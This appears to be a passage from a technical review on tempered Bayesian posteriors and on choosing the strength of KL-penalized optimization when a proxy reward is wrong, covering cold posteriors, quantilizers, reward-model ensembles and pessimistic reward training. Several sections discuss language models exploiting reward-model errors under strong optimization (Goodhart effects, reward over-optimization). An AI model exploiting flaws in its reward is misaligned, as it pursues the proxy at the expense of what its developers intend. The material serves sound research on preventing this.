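The density grows without bound as a predicted probability approaches zero, though, and because the weights can be arbitrarily large, the posterior does not integrate to a finite number. Marek and colleagues cap the density and call the result DirClip. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it came close to the accuracy of a cold posterior, but training was sometimes unstable, which they eased by starting from an already trained network. They also constructed a prior that becomes exactly the cold likelihood in the limit of low temperature, but it has so many separate peaks that sampling from it is nearly impossible.

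Their experiments also explain why a wider normal prior failed. A prior with a large variance produces confident networks before training, but at T = 1 the trained networks were unconfident whatever the variance. With a cold posterior, networks whose prior confidence was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, reached 99% on the training images. Marek and colleagues conclude that a prior has to refer to the predictions as well as the weights. Such a prior depends on the training images, though not on their labels. Some Bayesians will find this no cleaner than adding an exponent, and a posterior with an exponent is far easier to sample.

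### Underfitting as the common condition

The central claim of Zhang's doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), is that misspecification leads to a cold-posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data less well than it should.

A short calculation shows where the condition comes from. Let L(θ) be the log-likelihood of the training data, and let E_η be the average over the posterior with the likelihood raised to η. For a new observation z, the predicted probability is E_η[f(z | θ)], and the derivative of its logarithm is

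$$\frac{d}{d\eta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}[f(z \mid \theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{\eta, z}[L(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}[L(\theta)]$$

Here E_{η,z} is the average after also updating on z. A larger η predicts better if learning from new observations would, on average, improve the fit to the old ones, and a smaller η predicts better if it would worsen that fit. So η = 1 can be best only if learning from new data would, on average, leave the training loss unchanged.

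With a uniform prior, the ordinary posterior for the coin that landed heads 8 times in 10 tosses predicts heads with probability 0.75. If the true probability is 0.80, η above 1 predicts further tosses better because it moves the prediction toward the observed frequency of 0.80. If the true probability is 0.5, η below 1 is better because it moves the prediction back toward 0.5. If the true probability is exactly 0.75, η = 1 is best. The coin model is correct in all three cases, so a benefit from cooling on a single data set does not by itself show that a model is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, η = 1 is guaranteed to be best only on average over the coins the prior describes.

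The underfitting condition explains little in one sense, because finding that a sharper posterior predicts better is nearly the same as finding that the original was too blunt. But it does imply that cooling cannot help a posterior that already fits the training data as well as any parameter can, however wrong the model is. It also directs analysts to the training loss, which they can measure without any test data. On this account, augmentation, curated labels and overestimated noise are all causes of underfitting.

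Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, disagree with this account. They used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network, and found that on realistic models and data the randomness generally did not improve test accuracy. The coldest temperature, which leaves only the single network, was often the best. Where a warmer posterior gave better-calibrated probabilities, it was less accurate. They argue that a Bayesian method needs the temperature parameter because people judge it by test scores, which Bayes' rule is not designed to optimize, and not simply to repair a misspecified prior or likelihood.

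Their accuracy result may be due largely to the approximation. A bell-shaped distribution around one network misses the other regions of weights that fit the data. Izmailov and colleagues averaged networks from such regions and beat the single network by six percentage points. The other objection is harder to dismiss. One can always rewrite a tempered posterior as an ordinary posterior under another model, but that doesn't show that the other model is closer to the truth. An analyst who picks T because it scores best on held-out images justifies the choice by its score and adds the rewritten model afterwards.

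### Counting the evidence too often or too seldom

Statisticians who study misspecified models have mostly recommended exponents below 1, while deep-learning researchers have mostly found that exponents above 1 work better. The examples so far are consistent with each other once we compare how much evidence the model extracts from each observation with how much the observation contains.

| What is wrong | Evidence per observation | Direction of the correction |
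|---|---|---|
| A recorder logs every toss twice | Counted twice | η = 1/2 |
| The assumed noise is smaller than the real noise | Counted too heavily | η below 1 |
| The assumed noise is larger than the real noise | Counted too lightly | η above 1 |
| Each kept label stands for five matching answers | Counted once instead of five times | η = 5 |
| The likelihood averages over altered copies | Counted too lightly, if copies add information | η above 1 |

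Even the regression example of Grünwald and van Ommen fits this pattern. At the informative points, the real noise variance was twice what the best member of their model assumed. Each of those points therefore counted about twice as much as it should have, which suggests an exponent of 1/2, close to the value SafeBayes chose. Hypercompression caused much of the problem there, but this calculation correctly points to an exponent below 1.

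Misspecification can therefore call for either sharpening or flattening the posterior. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* adds that deep-learning researchers train large networks on big, nearly noiseless data sets and care about predictions, while statisticians of general Bayesian updating work with smaller, noisier data and care about the parameter. A model can easily overestimate the noise in the first setting and underestimate it in the second.

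Large samples do not make the issue go away for neural networks as they do for simple models. For a sample of size n, a result by Watanabe gives the expected log loss of the averaged predictions as the loss of the best parameter plus

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{a - v(\eta)}{\eta} + v(\eta)\right]$$

and smaller terms, where η is the exponent on prior and likelihood together. In a correct, well-behaved model with d parameters, a and v(η) both equal d/2, so the bracket is d/2 and η drops out. For neural networks a and v(η) generally differ and nobody knows how v changes with η, so theory gives no best exponent.

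The same paper proposes learning η instead. It raises the class probabilities to the power η, rescales them to sum to one, and searches for the weights and the η that together make the training labels most probable, stopping when the fit to held-out data no longer improves. In a general Bayesian posterior, a free constant in the loss makes it unsafe to learn η jointly with θ, but here the rescaling cancels that constant. In tests on regression and image classification, the method did about as well as trying nine values of η one by one, and it chose η without posterior sampling. It will tend to choose a large η for data with clean labels and a small one for noisy data, in line with the table above.

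### Cold posteriors in a decision task

These experiments all score predictions, but in *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) the posterior has to guide actions. The paper studies deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the total future reward of each available action. The network learns from the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between its current estimate and the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next situation. A Bayesian version puts a posterior on the weights, and an agent can explore by drawing one network from the posterior and acting as if that network were right.

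Van der Vaart and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave higher scores in reinforcement learning on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, when they compared T = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 over 50 runs each. Cooling helped even on Breakout, the game they had used to tune the other settings at T = 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, a group of networks trained at T = 0 also did better than the Bayesian posterior. These results are surprising because an agent whose posterior is too narrow may never try the best action, and then it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

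They had used no data augmentation and no labellers had curated the data, so neither could explain the effect, and they examined the prior and the likelihood instead. They trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 tasks and compared the resulting weights with the normal distribution that the prior assumes. The weights had much heavier tails and fitted a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and allows more extreme values, far better. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior improved performance with almost no overhead, and a prior learned from other tasks improved it further.

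The likelihood was harder to repair. The usual choice treats temporal-difference errors as normal, but statistical tests on 19 tasks frequently rejected this, and the logistic distribution that some researchers prefer did not fit either. The distribution of errors also changes as the agent learns. In a game without randomness, an agent that always plays the same best moves has no random error left, so a normal likelihood with a sizeable spread overstates the noise. Overstated noise was the reason for cooling in the regression of Adlam and colleagues, and it may be part of the reason here. Changing the exponent cannot fix everything, because a wrong likelihood can also centre the posterior on the wrong weights, even with unlimited data.

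The result shows that cold posteriors can improve more than test scores on curated image datasets. But van der Vaart and colleagues scored their agents on the same game rewards the agents learned from. The reward was not a proxy for another goal, so a sharper posterior could not lead an agent to exploit a difference between proxy and goal.

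## The case for treating optimization strength as a learning rate

Several papers argue that KL-penalized optimization is a kind of Bayesian inference. If it is, the reasons for choosing η might also be reasons for choosing β. Showing this requires a further argument about proxies that are wrong, and only parts of that argument exist.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues introduce an event O, which stands for "this answer is what we want", and let the reward fix its probability:

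$$P(O = 1 \mid y) = e^{r(y)}$$

Treating e^(r(y)) as a likelihood requires a reward r(y) that is never positive, since a probability cannot exceed one. With the base distribution p(y) as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior proportional to p(y)e^(r(y)), which is the KL-penalized optimum at β = 1. For example, if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, optimizing it at β = 1 gives the base model conditioned on being inoffensive.

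In this special case β has a natural default of 1, as η does. Suppose the base model gives two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a classifier puts their chances of being inoffensive at 0.5 and 0.9. At β = 1 the weights are 0.40 and 0.18, so the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. At β = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45, which is correct if each answer had to pass two independent checks. Tempering can also correct a miscalibrated classifier, as it can a miscalibrated likelihood. If the classifier reported 0.25 and 0.81 when the true chances were 0.5 and 0.9, β = 0.5 would correct it exactly.

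Most rewards are not log-probabilities. For those, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in the derivation and treat any other value as a rescaling of the reward, so the inference reading does not determine the scale. They acknowledge that this reading offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. They also take the reward model as given. They describe a reward that fails to capture people's preferences as a misspecified model, but draw no conclusion from this about the exponent.

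Fan extends the reading to supervised fine-tuning and to learning from examples in a prompt. In Fan's account, a developer first designs a target posterior by choosing a base model, a reward and a temperature, and then trains a network to match it. Fan warns that an overly sharp or poorly calibrated reward produces a target that overlaps little with the base model, which should make training unstable and lead to over-optimization.

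In the three-answer example from the first section, the overlap between the base model and the target shrinks quickly as β grows. By a standard formula for effective sample size, a thousand base samples reweighted by e^(βr) are equivalent to about 570 target samples at β = 0.5, about 40 at β = 1 and about 10 at β = 2. This is a good practical reason to limit β, but it would apply equally if the reward were perfect.

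Fan's experiments on small language models fit the account of overlap. Two common reinforcement-learning algorithms produced nearly identical updates when the samples came from near the reference model, but the cosine similarity of their updates fell from 1.00 to between 0.11 and 0.36 when the samples came from farther away. The experiments compare training methods and sampling conditions, but they don't test whether a worse reward calls for a smaller β.

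### The penalty as a hedge against a wrong reward

The penalty can also be interpreted as protection against errors in the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that penalties of this type hedge against the worst change to the reward that an imagined adversary could choose from a limited set.

For the KL penalty the set has a simple form. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of answer y, with negative values for increases, and require that

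$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\beta \Delta(y)}\big] \le 1$$

The expected loss under any distribution ν is then at most KL(ν ‖ p)/β, and the adversary reaches this bound by choosing Δ(y) = log(ν(y)/p(y))/β. So expected reward minus the KL penalty equals the worst-case expected reward.

At β = 1 in the three-answer example, the adversary takes 3.9 points from the third answer and raises the other two until all three score 1.1. At β = 0.5 it can take 4.5 points from the third answer, and at β = 2 only 2.3. Choosing β therefore means deciding how wrong the proxy might be, much as choosing Miller and Dunson's α means deciding how corrupted the data might be.

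But almost any penalty that spreads probability out corresponds to some set of errors, so having such a set is not a reason to choose the KL penalty. The designer still has to argue that the scorer's real errors lie in the KL penalty's set. Errors in that set can lower the score of an answer with base probability p(y) by at most log(1/p(y))/β points, or 4.6 for the third answer at β = 1. This limit is higher for rarer answers, as it should be for a scorer that has seen few unusual answers, but it grows slowly.

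### Setting the strength from a bound on reliability

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, proposed making the strength of optimization depend on how reliable the proxy is known to be. The designer first tests the proxy on ordinary behaviour, drawn from the base distribution, to get an upper bound on its average error there. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the proxy's average error under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that bound. The designer can then choose the softness, q, that gives the highest guaranteed average true value.

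Jessica Taylor had earlier proved a simpler version, in which the bound applies to the average distance between the proxy and the true value. Suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution and that the average error is at most δ. A quantilizer's expected proxy score is 1 − q/2, so its true score is at least

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{\delta}{q}$$

This is largest at q = √(2δ).

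| Bound on average error δ | Best fraction q | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

A more reliable proxy justifies stronger optimization, and the formula specifies how much stronger. Gillen's own version replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over possible true values, and looks for the policy whose worst case is best across all the value functions that the bound allows. In his toy examples, the result is often close to a quantilizer, but it sometimes avoids the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too uncertain.

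The proposal also applies to β. Gillen defines an effective q for any reweighting of the base distribution, as the average weight divided by the largest weight. For the KL penalty this is Z/e^(βr_max), where r_max is the top score. In the three-answer example, q is 0.11 at β = 0.5, 0.020 at β = 1 and 0.010 at β = 2, so no answer becomes more than about 9, 50 or 99 times as likely as under the base distribution. If scores have a maximum, a measured bound on the proxy's error can therefore set a ceiling on β.

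This is the closest thing to a rule for setting β based on how wrong the proxy is. But it assumes that all the proxy's error falls on the outcomes that optimization favors, which may be far too pessimistic. Theoretical bounds on a learned scorer's error can also be loose. Gillen cites one for an image classifier that allowed an error rate of about 16% when the estimated rate was 1.8%. Both problems make the optimizer weaker than necessary, and designers would be tempted to override the rule.

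### A tempered model that guides a search

Someone looking for the best alloy or the best settings for a machine may be able to run only a few dozen trials. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, called the surrogate, to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried point a predicted value and an uncertainty. Because the search returns to promising regions, the surrogate can become overconfident there, where its predictions matter most.

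In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, Li and Luo (2026) raise the surrogate's likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. As in the normal-mean example, this amounts to assuming a noise variance of σ²/α instead of σ². They illustrate the method by searching a curve with two peaks of height 0.93, starting from five random points. By the tenth step, the run with α = 0.1 had found one of the peaks, with a best noisy reading of 0.97. The runs with α = 0.5 and α = 1 had reached only about 0.82.

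Their theorem bounds the total regret after T trials, which is the sum of the gaps between the best possible value and the value at each point tried. The bound has the form

$$\kappa \sqrt{T}\left[\sqrt{A\,\gamma\,\frac{\alpha}{\ell}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\ell}}\right], \qquad \ell = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here γ measures how much T trials can reveal about the function, A is γ plus logarithmic terms, B measures how complicated the function is, and κ depends on the rule for choosing points. The first term comes from noise and shrinks as α falls. The second comes from smoothing the data too much. As α approaches zero, γ/ℓ approaches T/2, its largest possible value, and the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer shows that the search improves. Tempering therefore improves the guarantee only up to a point, which the theorem does not identify.

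The theorem also assumes that the noise is no more extreme than the model allows and that B is finite, which means the surrogate must be able to represent the function. The theorem supports tempering more as protection against noise in a short search than as a fix for a wrong model.

In practice, Li and Luo choose α during the search by a version of information matching. They compare the squared error that the surrogate expects with the squared error it makes:

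$$\hat\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{average predicted variance} + \text{noise variance}}{\text{average predicted variance} + \text{average squared error}}}\right\}$$

With a predicted variance of 0.01, a noise variance of 0.04 and an average squared error of 0.20, α is 0.49. It provably tends to 1 if the surrogate's errors vanish and to a value below 1 if they persist. The regret theorem covers only a fixed α, so it does not apply to this schedule.

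Li and Luo tested the schedule on 61 benchmark problems, with five runs for each combination of settings. They used four kinds of noise and three rules for choosing the next point: probability of improvement, expected improvement, and a third that gives more weight to large improvements. Tempering won on more problems than ordinary updating in nine of the twelve combinations, lost in two and tied in one. Its best result was 39 wins to 17, for expected improvement with normal noise. The p-value was 0.005, just above the roughly 0.004 that a simple correction for twelve comparisons would require. Across all twelve combinations, tempering had 386 wins to 302.

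The noise results are also surprising if tempering is seen as a remedy for misspecification. Tempering helped most clearly under normal noise, which the surrogate assumes, and gave mixed results under heavy-tailed noise, which violates that assumption. Li and Luo conclude that tempering corrects overconfidence but cannot replace a likelihood suited to heavy tails.

They also simulated a search for the most magnetic alloy of iron, gallium and palladium, based on 278 real measurements. The table gives the best sensor voltage after 30 steps, averaged over ten runs.

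| Rule for choosing the next alloy | Ordinary | Tempered |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 5.39 | 6.26 |
| Expected improvement | 6.21 | 7.26 |
| More weight on large improvements | 7.44 | 6.77 |
| Entropy search | 6.54 | 6.11 |

Tempering helped the cautious rules and hurt the two that already explored widely. The best result came from an exploratory rule without tempering.

A second case is Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a single draw from the posterior. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) reports that, in a choice between two options with yes-or-no rewards, moderate tempering made the worst runs less bad but raised the average regret when the prior was wrong. Choosing the exponent there means trading off average performance against protection from a bad run, and a designer with a doubtful proxy might also want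 to make that trade.

These experiments show that tempering a model can improve the actions it guides, but they don't show that lowering β would do the same. The search keeps measuring the true quantity, which corrects wrong predictions, while an agent optimizing a fixed proxy gets no such correction. Lowering α also makes the surrogate less certain, and the search rules favor uncertainty, so the search moves further from the points it has already measured. Lowering β instead keeps an optimizer closer to its base distribution.

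### Learning a reward that the model cannot represent

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies KL-penalized optimization itself when the reward model is wrong. In each round, a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives the true reward plus noise. It estimates the reward using a fixed set of functions, the best of which may be wrong by up to ζ for any situation and action.

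The learner adds to each estimate a bonus for uncertainty and a further ζ, and then tilts the reference distribution by the result. Hong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its total regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

$$\beta\left[\,d \log(N T/\text{failure probability}) + T\zeta^2\,\right]$$

where N is the number of candidate functions and d measures how hard they are to tell apart. (Their η is the β used here.) More data make the first term negligible per round but do nothing to the second, so a wrong model costs about βζ² in every round. For tasks with H steps the corresponding term is βH³Tζ².

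The dependence on the squared reward error follows from the algebra in the first section. Tilting by a wrong reward gives a loss of 1/β times the KL divergence between the wrong optimum and the right one. If the reward is wrong by at most ζ, that divergence is at most β²ζ²/2, so the loss is at most βζ²/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 5 and ζ = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.025 per round.

Regret here is the shortfall from the best value of the penalized objective at the same β, so the factor β is not an argument for choosing a small β. At β = 0, the learner can only copy the reference distribution, so it has zero regret but has learned nothing. Hong and colleagues take β as given, and their main results also assume that the learner knows ζ. The theorem shows how much regret a bounded error can cause at each β, but not which β to choose.

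### Calibration with equally reliable scores

None of these works checks, one by one, whether the statisticians' reasons for choosing η apply to a proxy reward. The arguments below are new and rest on algebra and invented numbers, not experiments.

Calibration carries over exactly in one case. Suppose the proxy reward is the true value V plus noise, that both are normally distributed across the answers from the base distribution, and that the noise is independent of V and equally large for every answer. An answer with a very high score was then probably lucky as well as good. Its expected true value is

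$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r] = k\,r + (1-k)\,m, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where m is the average score and k is the reliability of the proxy. A designer who would use inverse temperature β with a perfect reward should put this expectation where the reward stood. The term (1 − k)m is the same for every answer and cancels, which leaves

$$\nu^*(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{k\beta\, r(y)}$$

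The right exponent is therefore kβ. With k = 0.5, it is half of what a perfect reward would justify. In the three-answer example at β = 1, halving the exponent lowers the third answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.09.

This is the same kind of correction as in the normal-mean example, where the noise had four times the assumed variance and the right η was 1/4. The correction can also raise the exponent. If a scorer reports only half of every true difference, each proxy point corresponds to two true points and the exponent should double.

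Ignoring the correction can lead to much worse results. If scores under the base distribution are normal with variance s², optimization at strength β raises the average proxy reward by βs² and produces a KL divergence of β²s²/2. The reward gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and colleagues that found roughly this relation, and list it as something the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain. Let β₀ be the right strength for a perfect reward. The table gives the gain in true value minus the KL penalty, in units of β₀s².

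| Reliability k | Optimizing at β₀ | Optimizing at kβ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.03 |

At k = 0.5 the uncorrected optimizer does no better on this measure than the base distribution, and below that it does worse.

This argument assumes that the designer has a reason for the KL penalty apart from the noise. When the noise is equal everywhere, multiplying every score by k does not change their order, so someone who only wants the highest expected true value should pick the top-scoring answer whatever k is, even though its true value will tend to be lower than its score. The calculation converts a β₀ that is right for a perfect reward into a value that is right for a noisy one, but it cannot supply β₀.

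Korbak and colleagues offer one such reason, which is to keep the variety of the base model's answers even when the reward is perfect. But if the penalty is a hedge against errors in the proxy, as Brekelmans and colleagues describe, then also shrinking β by k risks counting the same errors twice. And if some answers have noisier scores than others, the correction changes the ranking of the answers, which no single exponent can do.

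### Hypercompression and coarsening

Grünwald and van Ommen's reason for a lower η does not carry over. It depends on hypercompression, the gain in log loss from averaging wrong models, and expected reward has no such bonus. If one policy earns an average of 2 and another earns 4, choosing between them by a coin toss earns exactly 3:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\frac{1}{2}\nu_1 + \frac{1}{2}\nu_2}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_1}[r] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu_2}[r]$$

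The same holds for any reward, proxy or gold, so a mixture can never earn more than the average of its members.

The KL penalty favours mixtures. If the base distribution is split evenly between two equally good answers, a policy that always gives one of them incurs a penalty, while an even mixture incurs none. But the designer chose that penalty, and it isn't misspecified. Hypercompression also needs an average that lies outside the model, whereas the optimization here ranges over all distributions of answers, which include every mixture.

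Coarsening applies to proxy optimization only by analogy. Miller and Dunson's exponent falls as data accumulate, but a proxy reward is a single function with no sample size, and scoring more answers with it doesn't change the error in each score.

Averaging n people's ratings to form the proxy resembles coarsening when those people share a bias. Suppose that, across answers, the true value has variance 1, the shared bias has variance 0.25 and each person's own error has variance 1. One rating then has a reliability of 0.44 and the average of ten has 0.74, but reliability cannot exceed 0.80 however many ratings are averaged. Extra ratings therefore justify a larger β only up to a ceiling, just as extra observations sharpen a coarsened posterior only up to a limit. This ceiling follows from the reliability calculation, so it needs no separate principle.

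Coarsening applies more directly one step earlier, when the reward model is fitted. If the reward model is a statistical model fitted to human ratings that may be slightly corrupted, a designer can raise the likelihood of those ratings to a power below one to weaken their influence, as Li and Luo weaken the influence of trials on their surrogate. That exponent is a learning rate in the statisticians' sense, but the designer still has to choose β afterwards.

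## The case for correcting the proxy instead of raising the temperature

Lowering β, which is the same as raising the temperature, makes an optimizer rely less on every proxy score, good or bad. People usually do this because some of the scores are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason for the KL penalty, which keeps a language model near a reference model. A model trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The opposing view is that designers should correct the estimate of value itself. On this view, a designer who knows that the proxy overrates certain answers should lower those answers' scores and then optimize without restraint.

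### Maximizing expected true value

Suppose the designer has a probability distribution over the true value V(y) of each answer, given all the proxy scores. Let f(y) be the expected true value under that distribution. A policy that draws answers from a distribution ν earns, on average,

$$\sum_y \nu(y)\, f(y)$$

This is an average of f, so it cannot exceed the largest value of f. If the designer's beliefs are correct, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest f. A KL penalty or a quantilizer can at best match it.

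Maximizing the raw proxy does not work as well because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimizes it. If ten answers have true values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent noise from the same distribution, the highest of the ten proxy scores averages 2.18. The true value of that answer averages only 1.09, because a top score is partly luck.

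Correct beliefs remove the disappointment. Half the variance of the scores is noise, so f is half of each score and predicts 1.09 for the winning answer. Picking the winner does not bias this prediction, because f already accounts for every score. The proxy is equally reliable for all the answers here, so their ranking stays the same. This is the case in which multiplying β by a constant makes the right correction.

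### Two answers that no β ranks correctly

The trouble starts when some scores are more reliable than others. Let the prior on true value be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Answer A has a proxy score of 3 with error variance 4. It might be an unusual answer, unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Answer B is more familiar, with a proxy score of 2 and error variance 0.25. For normal errors,

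$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r] = \frac{r}{1 + \text{error variance}}$$

This gives 3/5 = 0.6 for A and 2/1.25 = 1.6 for B, so B is better by 1 point despite its lower score.

If the base distribution gives A and B equal probability, optimizing the proxy makes the odds in favour of A e^β to 1, so any β above 0 makes A more likely than B. The best choice is β = 0, which keeps the probabilities equal and gives an average true value of 1.1. At β = 1, A has probability 0.73 and the average falls to 0.87. As β grows, it approaches 0.6. Optimizing the corrected scores at β = 1 instead gives B probability 0.73 and raises the average to 1.33, which approaches 1.6 as β grows.

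A negative β would rank B above A, but it would also rank a third answer, C, above B. C has a proxy score of 1 and error variance 0.25, and its expected true value is 0.8, half that of B. A quantilizer fails too, because it puts A in its slice first. A single η had the same limitation when two parameters needed corrections in opposite directions.

The KL penalty also accounts for how probable each answer was under the base distribution. If the base distribution gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9, optimization favors A only when β exceeds 2.2. The penalty can therefore substitute for a correction when the unreliable scores belong mostly to rare answers. But rarity is only a rough sign of an unreliable score, since a rare answer may be easy to score and a common one may exploit a flaw in the scorer.

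### Averaging over uncertainty inside the exponent

If KL-penalized optimization is Bayesian inference, it should have its own way to handle an uncertain reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived this method in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to score well on a reward model. The method they derived favours answers whose reward is uncertain.

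They start from the event O used by Korbak and colleagues, "this answer is what we want", and give it probability e^(βr). When r is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages this probability over the possible rewards. The optimizer then behaves as if the answer had a fixed reward of

$$\tilde r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

(Their β is the coefficient on the KL penalty, the inverse of the β here.) Suppose β = 1 and two answers each have an average reward of −1. The first is certain to have that reward, so its probability of O is e^(−1), or 0.37. The second has a reward of 0 or −2 with equal chance, so its probability of O is the average of 1 and 0.14, or 0.57. The optimizer therefore multiplies the uncertain answer's base probability by about 1.5 times as much as the certain answer's, although their average rewards are equal.

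For normal uncertainty with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(βr) is e^(βμ + β²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

$$\tilde r = \mu + \frac{\beta \sigma^2}{2}$$

The bonus for uncertainty grows with β, the strength of optimization. In the two-answer example, the designer's belief about A has mean 0.6 and variance 0.8, and the belief about B has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. The effective rewards are 0.6 + 0.4β and 1.6 + 0.1β. Above β = 3.3, the optimizer favors A again, even though the designer's beliefs are correct.

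The algebra is correct: if O were a real pass-or-fail test with these probabilities, the uncertain answer would be more likely to pass. But a designer who wants high true value does not care about such a test, and should put the average of r into the formula instead of the average of e^(βr). This counts against reading β as a learning rate when the reward is uncertain, because that reading, applied consistently, gives a bonus to the answers about which the proxy is least informative.

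### Pessimism about uncertain answers

Hahami and colleagues offer a second formula to prevent this. For each answer, an imagined adversary replaces the designer's belief about the reward, p(r | y), with a worse distribution Q, and pays a KL cost for the change:

$$\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, p(r \mid y)\big)\Big\} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta r}\big]$$

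This is the minimization that produced the general Bayesian posterior, with the reward in place of the loss, so Q is the belief tilted towards low rewards. If the reward is normally distributed under the original belief, the result is μ − βσ²/2. This adversary lowers the reward more for answers whose reward is uncertain, whereas the one Brekelmans and colleagues described could lower it more for answers that were rare under the base distribution. The table compares four ways of scoring A and B.

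| Score that the optimizer uses | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy | 3 | 2 | A |
| Expected true value | 0.6 | 1.6 | B |
| Average inside the exponent | 0.6 + 0.4β | 1.6 + 0.1β | B up to β = 3.3, then A |
| Pessimistic | 0.6 − 0.4β | 1.6 − 0.1β | B |

If the beliefs are correct, pessimism has no advantage over optimizing the expected true value, and it can make the optimizer pass over a good but uncertain answer. Pessimism is meant to protect against beliefs that may be wrong. How much protection to use is a separate decision from how far to let the language model move. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both, which they say is for simplicity. Their recommended weight on the variance, β/2, follows from that choice, so the designer still has a second strength to set.

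Researchers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues proposed using the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the pessimistic formula gives these three results when β is near 0, when β is very large, and when the uncertainty is normally distributed, respectively. Their example has ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect answer a high score while two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 4 and the two give it 0.

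| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Average minus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −1.07 |

At β = 3 the variance rule gives a reward below the lowest score from any of the ten models, which no distribution over their scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default, because small ensembles provide little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

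The paper contains no training experiments, so it does not test whether its pessimistic reward beats a lower β. The pessimistic reward also requires calibrated uncertainty, which a standard reward model does not provide because it outputs a single number. Ensembles can also fail, because their members can share failures, as Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024. When all ten models overrate the same answer, the variance is small and the penalty nearly disappears.

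*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from a single reward model. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of internal features of the answer, and that errors in the weights cause only a small average error on answers from the starting model. The possible error on a new answer then grows as its features move away from their usual values. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1 among the starting model's answers, and the mean squared error there is at most 0.04. The weight can then be off by at most 0.2, so the score of an answer whose feature equals 5 could be off by as much as 1 point. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty does not lower the score of a rare wording if its features are ordinary.

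### Training without a KL penalty

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a corrected reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Its method, PET, makes the reward model itself pessimistic.

1. Train an ordinary reward model on pairs of answers for which the preferred one is known.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 answers from a starting model and keep the one with the highest reward.
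3. Adjust the reward model to lower the score of that answer relative to an answer from a reference model, while still predicting the preferences in the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and then optimize a language model on the finished reward.

Step 3 pushes all high scores down. If an answer scores well because people preferred answers like it, lowering its score makes the reward model's predictions of their preferences worse. But if it scores well only because the preference data contain nothing similar, the reward model can lower its score with almost no loss of accuracy.

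Xu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a small language model, Pythia-1b, to summarize posts. They measured how often a larger model preferred Pythia's summaries to ones written by people.

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary proxy | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
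| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

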